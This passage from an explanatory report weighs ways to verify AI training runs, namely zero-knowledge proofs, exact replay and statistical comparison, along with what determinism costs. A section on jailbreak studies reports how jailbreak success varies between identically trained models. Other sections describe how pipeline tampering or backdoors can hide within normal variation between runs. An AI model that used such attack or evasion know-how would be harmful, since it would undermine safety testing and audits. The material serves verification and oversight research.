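Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, all of which are whole numbers. In BF16, which has eight significant binary digits, 6 is 192 × 2^−5 and 5 is 160 × 2^−5. To prove that 6 × 5 = 30, the constraints check that

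192 × 160 = 30,720 and (−5) + (−5) = −10

and 30,720 × 2^−10 is indeed 30. Adding the product to a running total takes more constraints, because they also have to line up the digits of the two numbers and check the rounding.

This representation can be exact only if the constraints describe how the actual chip rounds. The proposal assumes that the GPU adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest number according to the usual standard, but NVIDIA's matrix units don't do this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that each type of GPU currently needs its own hand-written constraints. Until someone writes and tests them, an honest trainer's proof could fail.

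### Measured and projected costs

Existing proof systems are slow even for small tasks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite one that took about an hour to prove a single use of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A newer one proved a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. VeriLoRA, the closest to training, took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite proofs of training for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model, that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself.

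Against this background, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that verifying a frontier training run could add less than 10% to its cost. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

1. Before the run, the trainer publishes hashes of the training specification, the data and the initial weights.
2. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic between machines, so that the trainer can't invent a run that never happened.
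3. The auditor picks a step, or part of one, and some random entries in its matrices.
4. The trainer repeats that part of the run and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen entries are correct and match the published hashes.

The scheme saves most of its cost by checking only a sample. For most matrices, the auditor picks 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

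0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20

If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same sample finds an error just 37% of the time.

The expected costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million, are:

| Part of the scheme | Share of training cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for a faster program than the one they have |
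| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Projected |
| Proofs | About 0.33% | Projected from assumed proving speeds and constraint counts |

Only the overhead of determinism was measured, and that was on a much smaller model on a single machine. The total also leaves out tensor parallelism, which makes determinism harder. The scheme doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about three years away, and they identify proving the backward pass as the greatest risk. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass for a full language model in its original floating-point arithmetic.

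The need for determinism also weakens the case for proofs as an alternative to replay, because the trainer has to repeat the selected steps and get exactly the same bits for the results to match the hashes. Hardware attestation doesn't require determinism.

The low cost of the proofs also depends on making very few of them. In the suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps, the auditor asks for ten proofs of a full step and many smaller ones, so each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a full proof. A full proof would cost about $14,000, while an average step costs $1,000 to train. Fully proving every step would therefore cost about 14 times as much as the training.

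## The case that exact reproduction is unnecessary

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs both need the trainer to produce the same bits twice, but many people who rely on a pipeline review don't care whether the bits match. The bank's reviewers want a customer-service model that gives correct answers, treats customers fairly and doesn't repeat complaint letters. Some people therefore think the bank should spend its money on controlling who can change the pipeline, recording every change, and testing the finished model.

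Suppose the bank trained a hundred models with the same approved pipeline. If they all behaved alike, reviewers wouldn't need to know which one the bank serves. If they behaved differently, reproducing one exactly wouldn't show whether it behaved well. Either way, reviewers would learn how the model behaves by testing it.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* comes closest to concluding that the differences between runs are harmless. Its result is limited to average accuracy, which for standard image classifiers varies significantly between runs on a given test set but little on the distribution the test images come from. One model may score higher than another because it happens to get a few more of those particular images right, and on a much larger test set the two would nearly tie.

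### Keeping a whole stack exact

Exact replay is also hard to achieve in practice because every part of the software stack must repeat its results, including the framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs, the custom kernels and the data loader. Some operations have no deterministic version, and trainers can't fix closed-source libraries themselves. Even after they get everything to work, any software update can break exact replay.

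When *mlf-core* (2021), a framework for deterministic machine learning, was being developed, its developers found that changing the GPU driver or an algorithm's implementation changed the results, and they concluded that the software stack has to stay the same. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), by Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, goes further and argues that nondeterminism isn't worth controlling unless it is controlled at every level. When they fixed all the random seeds, the hardware and software still produced substantial variation.

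To see how maintenance adds up, suppose that 40 components affect the arithmetic and that each has a 2% chance of changing the results when it is updated. If all 40 receive an update every quarter, the chance that nothing changes is

0.98^40 ≈ 45%

so engineers would have something to fix or approve in more than half of all quarters.

Exact replay doesn't require new software to match old software, though, because a trainer can archive each run's software image for a verifier to use. This works well for a short run like the bank's, but it is harder for runs like OPT-175B's, which moved to a new library version partway through, or Marin's, which moved to different chips. To replay these runs, a verifier would need every image and, without bitwise reproducible software, the matching hardware, perhaps years later.

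Hatta cites the opposite view from the US Software Engineering Institute, which argues that people often overstate the nondeterminism of machine learning and that it results from well-understood engineering problems. OPEN-1B supports this view, but Gensyn specialises in reproducible computation, so the objection is best read as a warning about the burden of upkeep for everyone else.

### Sixteen identical runs

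A reviewer who doesn't require exact reproduction needs to know how much honest runs differ. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained the image classifier WideResNet-28-10 sixteen times on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Every run used the same GPU model, software, settings and random seeds, so only implementation details, such as kernel selection and the order of additions, could cause differences.

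The overall accuracy of the 16 models ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, but their accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% didn't know or weren't sure that implementation could cause any variation.

These are differences between the best and worst of 16 models, and two models picked at random would usually be closer. The camel figures are consistent with 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21 pictures, so the class may have had very few test images. If so, the models probably differ less in how well they recognise camels in general. The software is old, and image classifiers are small by current standards, but later work has found the same pattern of similar averages and different details.

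### How one bit changes a model

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) explain why very small changes have large effects on training. They trained a small image classifier twice, changing only one initial weight between runs, by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one model had an accuracy of 41.3% and the other 30.9%. At the end of training, their accuracies were 90.1% and 90.0%.

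Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models for each source of variation. When they varied only the low-level GPU library, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 percentage points, and two models classified 10.5% of the test images differently on average. When they varied everything, including the initial weights and the order of the data, the figures were 0.26 points and 10.7%. Two models with nearly the same accuracy therefore disagreed, on average, about more than 1,000 of the 10,000 test images.

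Removing most sources of nondeterminism may hardly reduce the differences between models, because any source that remains can produce differences nearly as large as all the sources together. This is a good reason to take the maintenance objection seriously.

The stage of training also matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies deterministically on the same batches. They then measured the loss barrier between the final weights θ and θ′, which is the largest value of

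L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1, where L is the training loss. For example, if both models have a loss of 0.3 but the average of their weights has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.2. The models have then found different solutions, even though they perform equally well.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing as little as one weight early in training reliably led to a barrier, but the same change soon afterwards did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Summers and Dinneen found nearly the full variation in accuracy even when they introduced nondeterminism after 50 of 500 passes. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Kwok and colleagues made a single change, while Summers and Dinneen kept the nondeterminism on until the end of training.

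### Who gets the errors

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten copies of each of several image classifiers. When only the implementation varied, ResNet-50's accuracy on the large ImageNet dataset had a standard deviation of just 0.05 points. On smaller datasets, they found that accuracy for individual classes varied much more than overall accuracy.

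Zhuang and colleagues also trained a model to detect an attribute in about 163,000 photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the photographs showed men with the attribute, while 22,880 showed women with it. The results for men and for older people varied disproportionately between runs, which they attribute to the shortage of positive examples. They conclude that deterministic tools are critical for safety in areas such as credit scoring and health care.

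Fixing every source of randomness in training would give the same model each time, but it could be one of the models that make more mistakes about older people. Someone would still have to test each group separately to find out.

### Language models with different seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. There were ten models of each size, trained with the same code, settings and documents but different initial weights and batches. Within each size, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent.

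The individual answers were less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree, and p_c is the share on which they would agree by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If each question has four equally likely answers, p_c is 25%, so two models agree on about 62.5% of questions.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with spikes in their loss. A verifier picking two of the ten largest models at random would have had a 16 in 45 chance of getting one outlier and one ordinary model. An honest trainer could easily fail such a comparison.

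### Safety training and jailbreaks

Safety tests show the same split between average and particular behaviour. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that try to get a model to answer a harmful request. They started from 75 models with 1 billion parameters each, which other researchers had trained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They gave each one the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models, then collected 20 responses from each model to 3,212 prompts.

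For each prompt, they calculated how often each model failed to refuse, then measured how these rates correlated between models. A correlation of 1 means the same prompts tend to work on both models. The figures below come from the main data collection, except the last, which is an average over pairs from different collections. All are corrected for the noise from sampling responses.

| What two models have in common | Correlation |
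| --- | --- |
| The same pre-training run | 0.985 |
| The same data and pre-training seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different pre-training seeds | 0.814 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

The second row matters most for a pipeline review. Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice from its original seed, on their own GPUs. The correlation between the two repeats was only 0.851, even though both used the same hardware and software. Repeating a run without deterministic software was therefore not much better than starting from a new seed.

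The practical effect is moderate. The prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another run with the same data. The single best method was less stable, which matters because attackers and testers often look for it. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs with different pre-training seeds, compared with 67% of pairs where only the safety-training seed differed.

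A retrained copy is a poor substitute for the released checkpoint in a safety test. This supports the case for testing the finished model, but it also means that anyone who rebuilds a model for independent testing needs an exact copy to be sure it has the same weaknesses.

The differences can even help identify a model. Chang and colleagues used responses to 50 random prompts to match a model to the correct one of 75 pre-training runs in 98% of cases. A verifier could use a similar test to check which base model a company fine-tuned, without replaying any training. So far the test has worked only when the two models had the same type of safety training, and it wouldn't show whether somebody had poisoned a few documents.

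Changing the seed in fine-tuning alone can also produce noticeable differences. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety-training methods on the language model Qwen3-8B. Between seeds, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, while the share of harmless requests wrongly refused differed by up to 8.0 points on one test. Two seeds are too few to measure the spread well, but a verifier can't use the same tolerance for every measure.

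### What a statistical comparison requires

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of reproducibility and recommends choosing one and its acceptance test before the run. The paper is about running models, but the levels also make sense for training. Statistical reproducibility requires average results over repeated runs to agree within a declared interval. Task-level reproducibility lets the outputs differ as long as a stated outcome, such as correctness or safety, stays within a tolerance. Bitwise replay requires identical outputs. The paper recommends statistical reproducibility for most research claims and bitwise replay for forensic audits.

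A statistical comparison needs a stated measure, because two models can match on average accuracy and differ in their refusals. It needs several honest runs to show how much the measure normally varies. It also needs a tolerance chosen beforehand, since otherwise a trainer could pick a tolerance that the model meets after seeing the results.

The measure also has to be reliable. In *PolyPythias*, gender bias scores varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that poor benchmarks caused the variation. An unreliable measure makes honest training runs appear to vary more, which makes tampering easier to hide.

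*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) proposes a measure of how representative one trained model is of its training process. The method compares the distributions of the models' outputs before they are turned into decisions, so it can detect differences that don't change a model's accuracy. This is closer to what a reviewer needs than comparing two scores, but it still requires models from several runs.

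### Why one retraining says little

Suppose the bank's verifier measures how often the released model fails to refuse harmful requests, then retrains the model n times and averages the same measure. If σ is the standard deviation between honest runs, the difference between the released model and the average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1 + 1/n)

Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points for their models. Suppose the same spread applies here, follows a bell curve and is known in advance. Suppose also that the verifier sets the tolerance so that 95% of honest models pass, and that somebody has tampered with the pipeline in a way that raises the measure by 5 points on average.

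| Number of retrainings | Tolerance in percentage points | Chance of detecting the tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 24% |
| 10 | 7.1 | 28% |
| Unlimited | 6.7 | 31% |

Extra retrainings help little because the bank has released only one model. They give the verifier a better estimate of the approved pipeline's average, but that pipeline could still have produced the released model and scored 5 points above average by chance.

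The verifier probably doesn't know σ and has to estimate it from the retrainings, which requires more than one. If the estimate happened to be right, the usual correction for small samples would widen the tolerance to about 17 points with three retrainings, and the tolerance would be about 8 points with ten. Chang and colleagues cite a study that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU. Ten retrainings of that size would take about 150,000 GPU-hours.

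A passed test also does not prove that the models came from the same pipeline. With one retraining, even if both models got the same score, a standard 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two pipelines' averages would run from −8 to +8 points, so the result would be compatible with the tampering in this example.

Someone who cares only about the released model's behaviour can test that model directly and doesn't need to compare it with a retrained copy. They can measure its refusal rate as precisely as they like by giving it more prompts.

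### Changes that hide in the spread

Advocates of exact replay reply that a small deliberate change may fall within the ordinary variation. The 312 complaint letters made up less than 0.1% of the bank's 384,000 conversations, and removing them would probably change the average scores by much less than 5 points. A backdoor might not affect the scores at all. Donaghy and colleagues accept only identical bits, which rules out such changes.

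Accidental errors can hide in the same way. Shanmugavelu and colleagues describe this problem in scientific computing, where programmers often check a program by comparing its result with a reference value. Some tests for CP2K, a program that simulates molecules, allow an error of only 10^−14. But in one of the researchers' trials, adding a million random numbers in a different order changed the sum by about 4 × 10^−13. Programmers then either get false alarms or loosen the tolerance, which may let a real bug pass.

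Exact repetition also makes it easier to investigate a strange result. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) gives the example of a researcher whose models usually reach 91% to 94% accuracy, but one reaches only 74%. If the researcher can repeat the bad run exactly, they can look for the step where it went wrong. Otherwise, the next run may well succeed and leave the cause unknown.

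These replies are strong against anyone who relies on average scores to detect tampering. They are weaker against a bank that also controls access to its data and code, because an outsider would first have to get past those controls. But an insider who can get around them may also be able to falsify the records.

### Reproducing a bad pipeline

People who consider exact reproduction unnecessary can answer that it doesn't show whether the pipeline is sound. An exact replay would not have caught the bank's complaint letters, for example, because they were in the approved data.

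The matrix multiplication errors on Apple's GPUs show that the same is true of software bugs. When Niimi fed one oversized batch to a public model that sorts text into three sentiment classes, a third of the outputs were wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 7 points, but on the affected texts the model missed almost every example of two classes. Replay on the same type of machine or a test of average accuracy might have missed the problem, but checking each class separately would have made it obvious.

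Exact replay can also succeed for a model that is not typical of its pipeline. A developer could train with ten seeds, release the model with the best test scores and publish a record that lets anyone reproduce that run bit for bit. The record would be accurate, but reviewers wouldn't know about the other nine runs or how much worse they were. To judge the pipeline, they would need the results of all ten.

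Deterministic software would make those results more informative. If each run repeats exactly, reviewers can change only one data file or setting and know that any difference in the model comes from that change. They would still need to repeat the comparison with several seeds, because even a harmless change can make a single run turn out differently.

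## What determinism costs

Published figures for the slowdown from determinism range from less than 1% more training time to a run that takes twelve times as long. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the software guarantees. Some systems produce bitwise identical results only when the same machines repeat a run with the same settings, while others also do so when the parallelism layout changes or when the run moves to another manufacturer's chips.

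### Repeated runs, new layouts and other hardware

A small test by Rhyner and colleagues shows that repeatability on one setup doesn't guarantee the same results on another. They put 32 general-knowledge questions to the language model Qwen3-8B, first one at a time on one AMD GPU, then in batches of four spread over four GPUs. Both PyTorch's deterministic mode and ordinary 4-bit arithmetic gave identical answers on repeated runs of the same setup. Changing the setup altered 7 of the 32 answers in deterministic mode, all 32 with 4-bit arithmetic, and none with CertiSum's exact arithmetic.

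A verifier who replays steps on the trainer's own cluster needs only repeatability. A verifier with fewer GPUs needs either results that don't depend on the GPU layout or software that can imitate the original layout. An outside verifier with different chips also needs results to match across hardware.

The overhead of determinism can vary widely within a single system, depending on what the system guarantees. EasyScale (Li et al., 2023) keeps training results identical when the number of data-parallel GPUs changes. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as less than 1%, but as 236% when results must match across different types of GPU, measured on convolutional networks.

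Even with exact arithmetic, a run won't reproduce if a new GPU layout changes the batches. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that keeps each global batch identical when the number of GPUs changes, as long as the data recipe stays fixed. The loader doesn't control the order of additions, which needs a separate fix.

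### Repeating a run on the same machines

The 2% figure is for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models. Rhyner and colleagues take it from an October 2026 post by Aithal and colleagues on NVIDIA's technical blog, and list it for training in 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. The mode's guarantee covers only repeated runs. The figure comes from the vendor, but it is plausible because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured 1.6–8.2% on a single machine.

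Attention can cost far more, because a deterministic kernel makes the cores take turns when they add to a query's gradient. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduces the throughput of FlashAttention-3's backward pass by up to 37.9%. The operation then takes

1 / (1 − 0.379) ≈ 1.61

times as long.

Much of the lost time is waiting. Suppose three cores each hold one block of keys and all start with query block 0. They finish their calculations together, but core 1 has to wait for core 0 to add its result, and core 2 has to wait for both. DASH, Qiang and colleagues' method, staggers the work:

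- Core 0 processes query blocks 0, 1, 2.
- Core 1 processes query blocks 1, 2, 0.
- Core 2 processes query blocks 2, 0, 1.

At any moment, each core is now adding to a different total, so none has to wait. Each total still receives its contributions in a fixed order. For query block 0, that order is core 0, core 2, core 1.

Language models add a complication because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Keys near the end of a text are relevant to few queries, so the cores that hold them finish early and sit idle. DASH pairs the blocks that have the most work with those that have the least. Let n be the number of blocks, c the time to calculate one contribution and r the time to add it. In Qiang and colleagues' simplified model, the time per attention head falls from about n(c + r) to

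(n + 1)(c + r) / 2

which is nearly half when n is large. On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, the actual speedup was at most 1.28×. Even if that best case applied to the worst slowdown, deterministic attention would still take about 1.26 times as long as the ordinary version. DeepSeek-V4's separate buffers for each core also avoid the waiting, but they take extra memory and an extra round of additions.

These losses affect only one operation in the training step. If attention's backward pass normally takes a fraction a of the step and now takes 61% longer, the whole step takes 0.61 × a longer. That is about 6% if a is 10%, and 24% if a is 40%. A large loss in attention can therefore add little to total training time, especially with a better attention kernel.

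The overhead can also be much larger than 2%. Rhyner and colleagues timed BF16 training with and without PyTorch's deterministic mode on one to four AMD MI350X GPUs. Calculated from their ratios, the mode added roughly 7% to 44% to step time at the larger input sizes. For Qwen3-8B on one GPU, it added about 19% with four sequences of 4,096 tokens and about 44% with one sequence of 16,384. Both inputs contain the same number of tokens, but attention takes more computation in the longer sequence, which probably explains most of the difference.

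Developers may also have to give up a fast kernel to get determinism. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable reinforcement learning, tells users to uninstall FlashAttention-3 before turning on the deterministic mode of Megatron-LM, the training software that contains Megatron Core. It also has them fix the algorithm that adds numbers across GPUs. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats fixing seeds as a low-overhead step and bitwise determinism as a separate goal with performance trade-offs.

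### How CertiSum avoids rounding

Most deterministic systems fix the order in which they round. CertiSum looks for sums in which no rounding can happen, because those give the same bits in any order.

MXFP4 makes such sums common. Apart from the sign, each 4-bit number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with 31 neighbours. Measured in a small enough unit, all the numbers in a row are therefore whole numbers, and so are their products. FP32 can store every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. Let a_k and b_k be the whole numbers in two rows of length K. If

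|a_1 b_1| + |a_2 b_2| + … + |a_K b_K| < 2^24

then no partial sum can reach 2^24, whichever terms the hardware adds first.

If every block had the same scale, a_k and b_k would be at most 12. Each product would be at most 144, so any sum of up to about 116,000 products would be exact. Rounding is possible mainly when the scales differ a lot, because numbers in a block with a large scale are very large multiples of the smallest unit.

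Adding up all these magnitudes for every output would take about as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead collects three values for each row while it converts the numbers to 4 bits: the sum of their magnitudes L, the largest magnitude M and the sum of their squares Q. The total above can't exceed the smallest of

L_a M_b, M_a L_b and √(Q_a Q_b)

For the rows (1, 12, 3) and (4, 2, 6), the true total is 46, and the three limits are 96, 144 and about 93. Since 93 is far below 2^24, CertiSum can certify the result without calculating the total. It can reuse a row's three values for every output that involves the row, so each check is equally quick regardless of the row's length.

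If this check fails, CertiSum tries two tighter but slower ones. If those also fail, it recomputes the output exactly, for example by splitting the sum into pieces short enough to compute exactly and merging them without rounding. On web text, 99.2% of the outputs needed no more than the 24 binary digits that FP32 provides.

That percentage makes the method's overhead look smaller than it is. For attention and nearly all the multiplications that compute weight gradients, CertiSum skips the fast route and uses exact kernels. These operations account for 46–68% of the matrix-multiplication work in a training step.

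To keep the bits the same across layouts, CertiSum also has to merge sums from different GPUs exactly. Suppose one GPU's part of a sum is 2^24 + 1 and another's is −2^24. FP32 would round the first part to 2^24, and the total would be 0 instead of 1. CertiSum keeps all the digits until it has combined the parts. It also groups numbers into blocks of 32 by their position in the whole matrix, so dividing the matrix differently doesn't change their scales.

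The proof of exactness assumes that a chip's matrix unit returns the exact result whenever FP32 can store it. A unit that drops too many digits while aligning numbers would break this assumption without warning. Rhyner and colleagues therefore say the assumption has to be validated on each type of chip.

### What CertiSum adds to a training step

Rhyner and colleagues compared CertiSum with a version of the same software that rounds normally, timing Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen3-14B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B on one, two or four MI350X GPUs. Exactness added 11.8–60.5% to the step time at the larger input sizes and 15.4–77.3% at the smaller ones. The increase is probably larger for smaller inputs because each multiplication brings some fixed work, which takes up a larger share of a shorter step.

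The slowdown also depends on the training data. When Rhyner and colleagues switched from web text to source code, CertiSum's steps took 16–22% longer because it did more checking and exact computation. Without exact arithmetic, step time changed by less than 0.5%. A developer therefore can't use a test on one kind of text to estimate how long a whole run will take.

Whether CertiSum slows training depends on what it replaces. With Qwen3-8B on one GPU and four sequences of 4,096 tokens, a training step with CertiSum took 823 milliseconds. That is 57% longer than a step in MXFP4 with ordinary rounding, but 12% shorter than one in ordinary BF16 and 26% shorter than one in deterministic BF16.

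The comparison with BF16 leaves out how much a model learns from each token. NVIDIA reports that, in a trillion-token test, an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 36% more tokens in MXFP4 to match its final loss in NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format. If MXFP4 also needed 36% more tokens than BF16, the 12% reduction in time per step would become about a 20% increase in total training time (0.88 × 1.36 ≈ 1.20). NVIDIA has an interest in this comparison. Any extra training time due to the format would add to CertiSum's measured overhead.

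CertiSum could probably be adapted to NVFP4, because the scales that NVFP4 numbers share also fit the method, but it would need new checks and kernels. NVIDIA's training recipe for NVFP4 also rounds some numbers up or down at random, so every machine would have to make the same random choices.

There is still little evidence that training stays exact over long runs. CertiSum gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips, but its 200 test steps covered only about 0.8 million tokens, while OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion. The cross-vendor test also used a four-GPU layout that didn't split any sum between GPUs, although a separate test on AMD hardware did. Rhyner and colleagues used NVIDIA's chips only to check whether the results matched bit for bit, so all the overhead figures are for AMD.

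### Reproducibility and 8-bit training in OPEN-1B

OPEN-1B, by contrast, was a long run with a well-tested guarantee of reproducibility and a very large overhead. Donaghy and colleagues compared three versions of its training software with the same architecture, data and batch size. On one machine with eight H100s, ordinary PyTorch in BF16 processed 288,000 tokens per second. Gensyn's reproducible software processed 23,600 in BF16 and 42,100 in the 8-bit format that the released run used.

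Reproducible BF16 was 12.2 times slower than ordinary BF16. Moving to 8-bit arithmetic made the reproducible version 1.8 times faster, which reduced the gap to 6.8 times. Eight-bit training would presumably make ordinary PyTorch faster too, so the gap at equal precision would probably be larger than 6.8 times. Some of the gap must also come from how well engineers have tuned each set of kernels, rather than from reproducibility itself.

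With six machines, the slowdown was only 5.2 times. OPEN-1B used about 5% of the GPUs' theoretical computing power, compared with 27% for ordinary PyTorch. The slowdown was smaller because PyTorch scaled worse, not because the reproducible software became more efficient. PyTorch finishes its calculations faster, so it spends a larger part of each step waiting for the slow network. On a cluster with a faster network, the slowdown might well be closer to 6.8 times.

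Adding numbers across machines in a fixed order also took longer than using NVIDIA's communication library. In a separate test with 804 megabytes of gradients per GPU, it took 13% longer on two machines and 3.5 times as long on six. Six isn't a power of two, so pairing up the machines leaves some over and requires extra exchanges.

Hashing adds about 6 seconds to every step, or 21% of the time on six machines. Donaghy and colleagues rightly attribute this time to auditing, because the run would be just as reproducible without hashes, although an auditor would have nothing to compare between checkpoints. The 5.2–6.8 range excludes hashing. With hashing on, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for ordinary PyTorch, 6.7 times as many. At PyTorch's speed, 400 billion tokens would have taken about 4 days instead of 27.8. Much of the hashing time should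 be avoidable, since OPEN-1B copied its data from the GPUs to the host computer to hash it.

The cause of the loss gap of about 0.2 between OPEN-1B and the BF16 comparison is harder to identify. Loss is measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), so a model whose loss is 0.2 higher gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to 8-bit training, which makes sense because fixing the order of additions should leave accuracy about the same on average. To confirm this, they would have to train a reproducible BF16 model on the same data, but they used the reproducible BF16 version only to measure speed.

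If OPEN-1B has the higher loss, the gap is not a minor one. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on held-out text, with T for billions of training tokens:

L(T) ≈ 3.44 × T^(−0.050)

Reducing the loss by 0.2 at the end of this curve would take about five times as many tokens. This is a rough extrapolation far beyond the end of the run, but it suggests that 8-bit arithmetic could matter as much as the slower kernels. The use of 8 bits is an indirect result of reproducibility, because Gensyn chose it mainly to recover some of the lost speed.

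Eight-bit training was also unstable because the scale of the 8-bit numbers drifted until rounding errors swamped the weights in the first part of the network. Gensyn solved this by recalculating the scale from the weights at every step. This takes about 2% of the step time, compared with an overhead of about 70% for abandoning 8-bit arithmetic.

Donaghy and colleagues give the slowdown as one reason Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, and OLMo 2 1B averaged 61.5.

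### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The main figures are below. Those for Megatron Core, RepDL and the two inference methods come from Rhyner and colleagues, and the range for PyTorch's deterministic mode follows from their ratios. RepDL, by Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), is a library for bit-level reproducible training and inference.

| Method | Same bits after | Precision | Scale tested | Baseline | Overhead |
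| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megatron Core | A repeated run | FP8, FP4 | Not listed | Non-deterministic training | 2% |
| FlashAttention-3, deterministic | A repeated run | 16-bit | Attention backward pass only | Its non-deterministic version | Up to 37.9% less throughput |
| DASH | A repeated run | 16-bit | Attention backward pass only, H800 GPUs | Deterministic FlashAttention-3 | None; up to 1.28× faster |
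| PyTorch's deterministic mode | A repeated run | BF16 | 8–14 billion parameters, 1–4 GPUs | Ordinary BF16 | About 7–44% |
| CertiSum | A repeated run, a new layout or another vendor's chips | MXFP4 | 8–14 billion parameters, 1–4 GPUs; 200 steps at 8 billion | Same software with ordinary rounding | 11.8–60.5% |
| OPEN-1B's software, 8-bit | A replay on other hardware that imitates the layout | 8-bit integers, BF16 | 1.6 billion parameters, 8–48 GPUs | Ordinary BF16 | 5.2–6.8× the time |
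| OPEN-1B's software, BF16 | The same | BF16 | The same, in short timing tests | Ordinary BF16 | 8.8–12.2× the time |
| RepDL | A move to other hardware, in part | FP32 | Not listed | Not listed | Not reported |
| Thinking Machines' kernels | A repeated run or a new batch size | BF16 | Inference only | Ordinary inference | 1.6–2.1× the time |
| Zhang and colleagues' kernels | A new batch size or tensor-parallel layout | BF16 | Inference only | Ordinary inference | 22–63% |

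The figures in the last column of this table aren't directly comparable, because the systems make different guarantees and are measured against different baselines. Megatron Core ranks ahead of CertiSum in that column, but it doesn't promise the same bits on a different number of GPUs. CertiSum's time of 823 milliseconds is a 57% overhead or a 12% saving, depending on the baseline, and OPEN-1B has no 8-bit baseline. A loss in throughput also looks smaller than the equivalent increase in time, so attention that loses 37.9% of its throughput takes 61% longer.

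The figures also cover different work. Liu and Sharma's figure of up to 1.19 times the normal training time includes recording and replaying steps, which the CertiSum and PyTorch figures leave out.

Even so, the overhead of repeatability on the same machines looks acceptable for most training, provided that the team has a good deterministic attention kernel and tests it on texts of the right length. Getting results to agree across layouts and manufacturers may take less than twice the training time, but the only evidence for this here comes from CertiSum, on at most four GPUs.

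A fivefold or sixfold slowdown is a much smaller burden for a small run than for a large one. If the bank's fine-tuning took three hours on one eight-GPU machine, a slowdown of 6.8 times would extend it to about 20 hours, which the bank could probably accept for a model it trains a few times a year. On a $100 million training run, even the lower factor of 5.2 would add $420 million, while a 2% overhead would add $2 million.

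### Large clusters and reinforcement learning

None of these overheads was measured in a frontier-scale run that produced the same bits on two manufacturers' chips. Small tests can overstate or understate the overhead at that scale. Large clusters spend more time on communication, which can hide slow kernels, as it did for OPEN-1B. But they also split more sums between GPUs, so an exact method has more partial results to send and merge. CertiSum also hasn't been timed on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

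The table also has no figure for a long reinforcement-learning run, where sampling answers can take much of the time and inference overheads therefore add to training time. If sampling normally takes 70% of a step and becomes slow enough to take 1.6 times as long, the whole step takes 42% longer, even with no slowdown in the training engine.

Exactness in reinforcement learning seems possible on a small scale. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a sampling engine and a training engine whose results match bit for bit. The script in vLLM's guide trains a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Training models of this size doesn't require dividing the work across hundreds of GPUs.

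### What exactness saves

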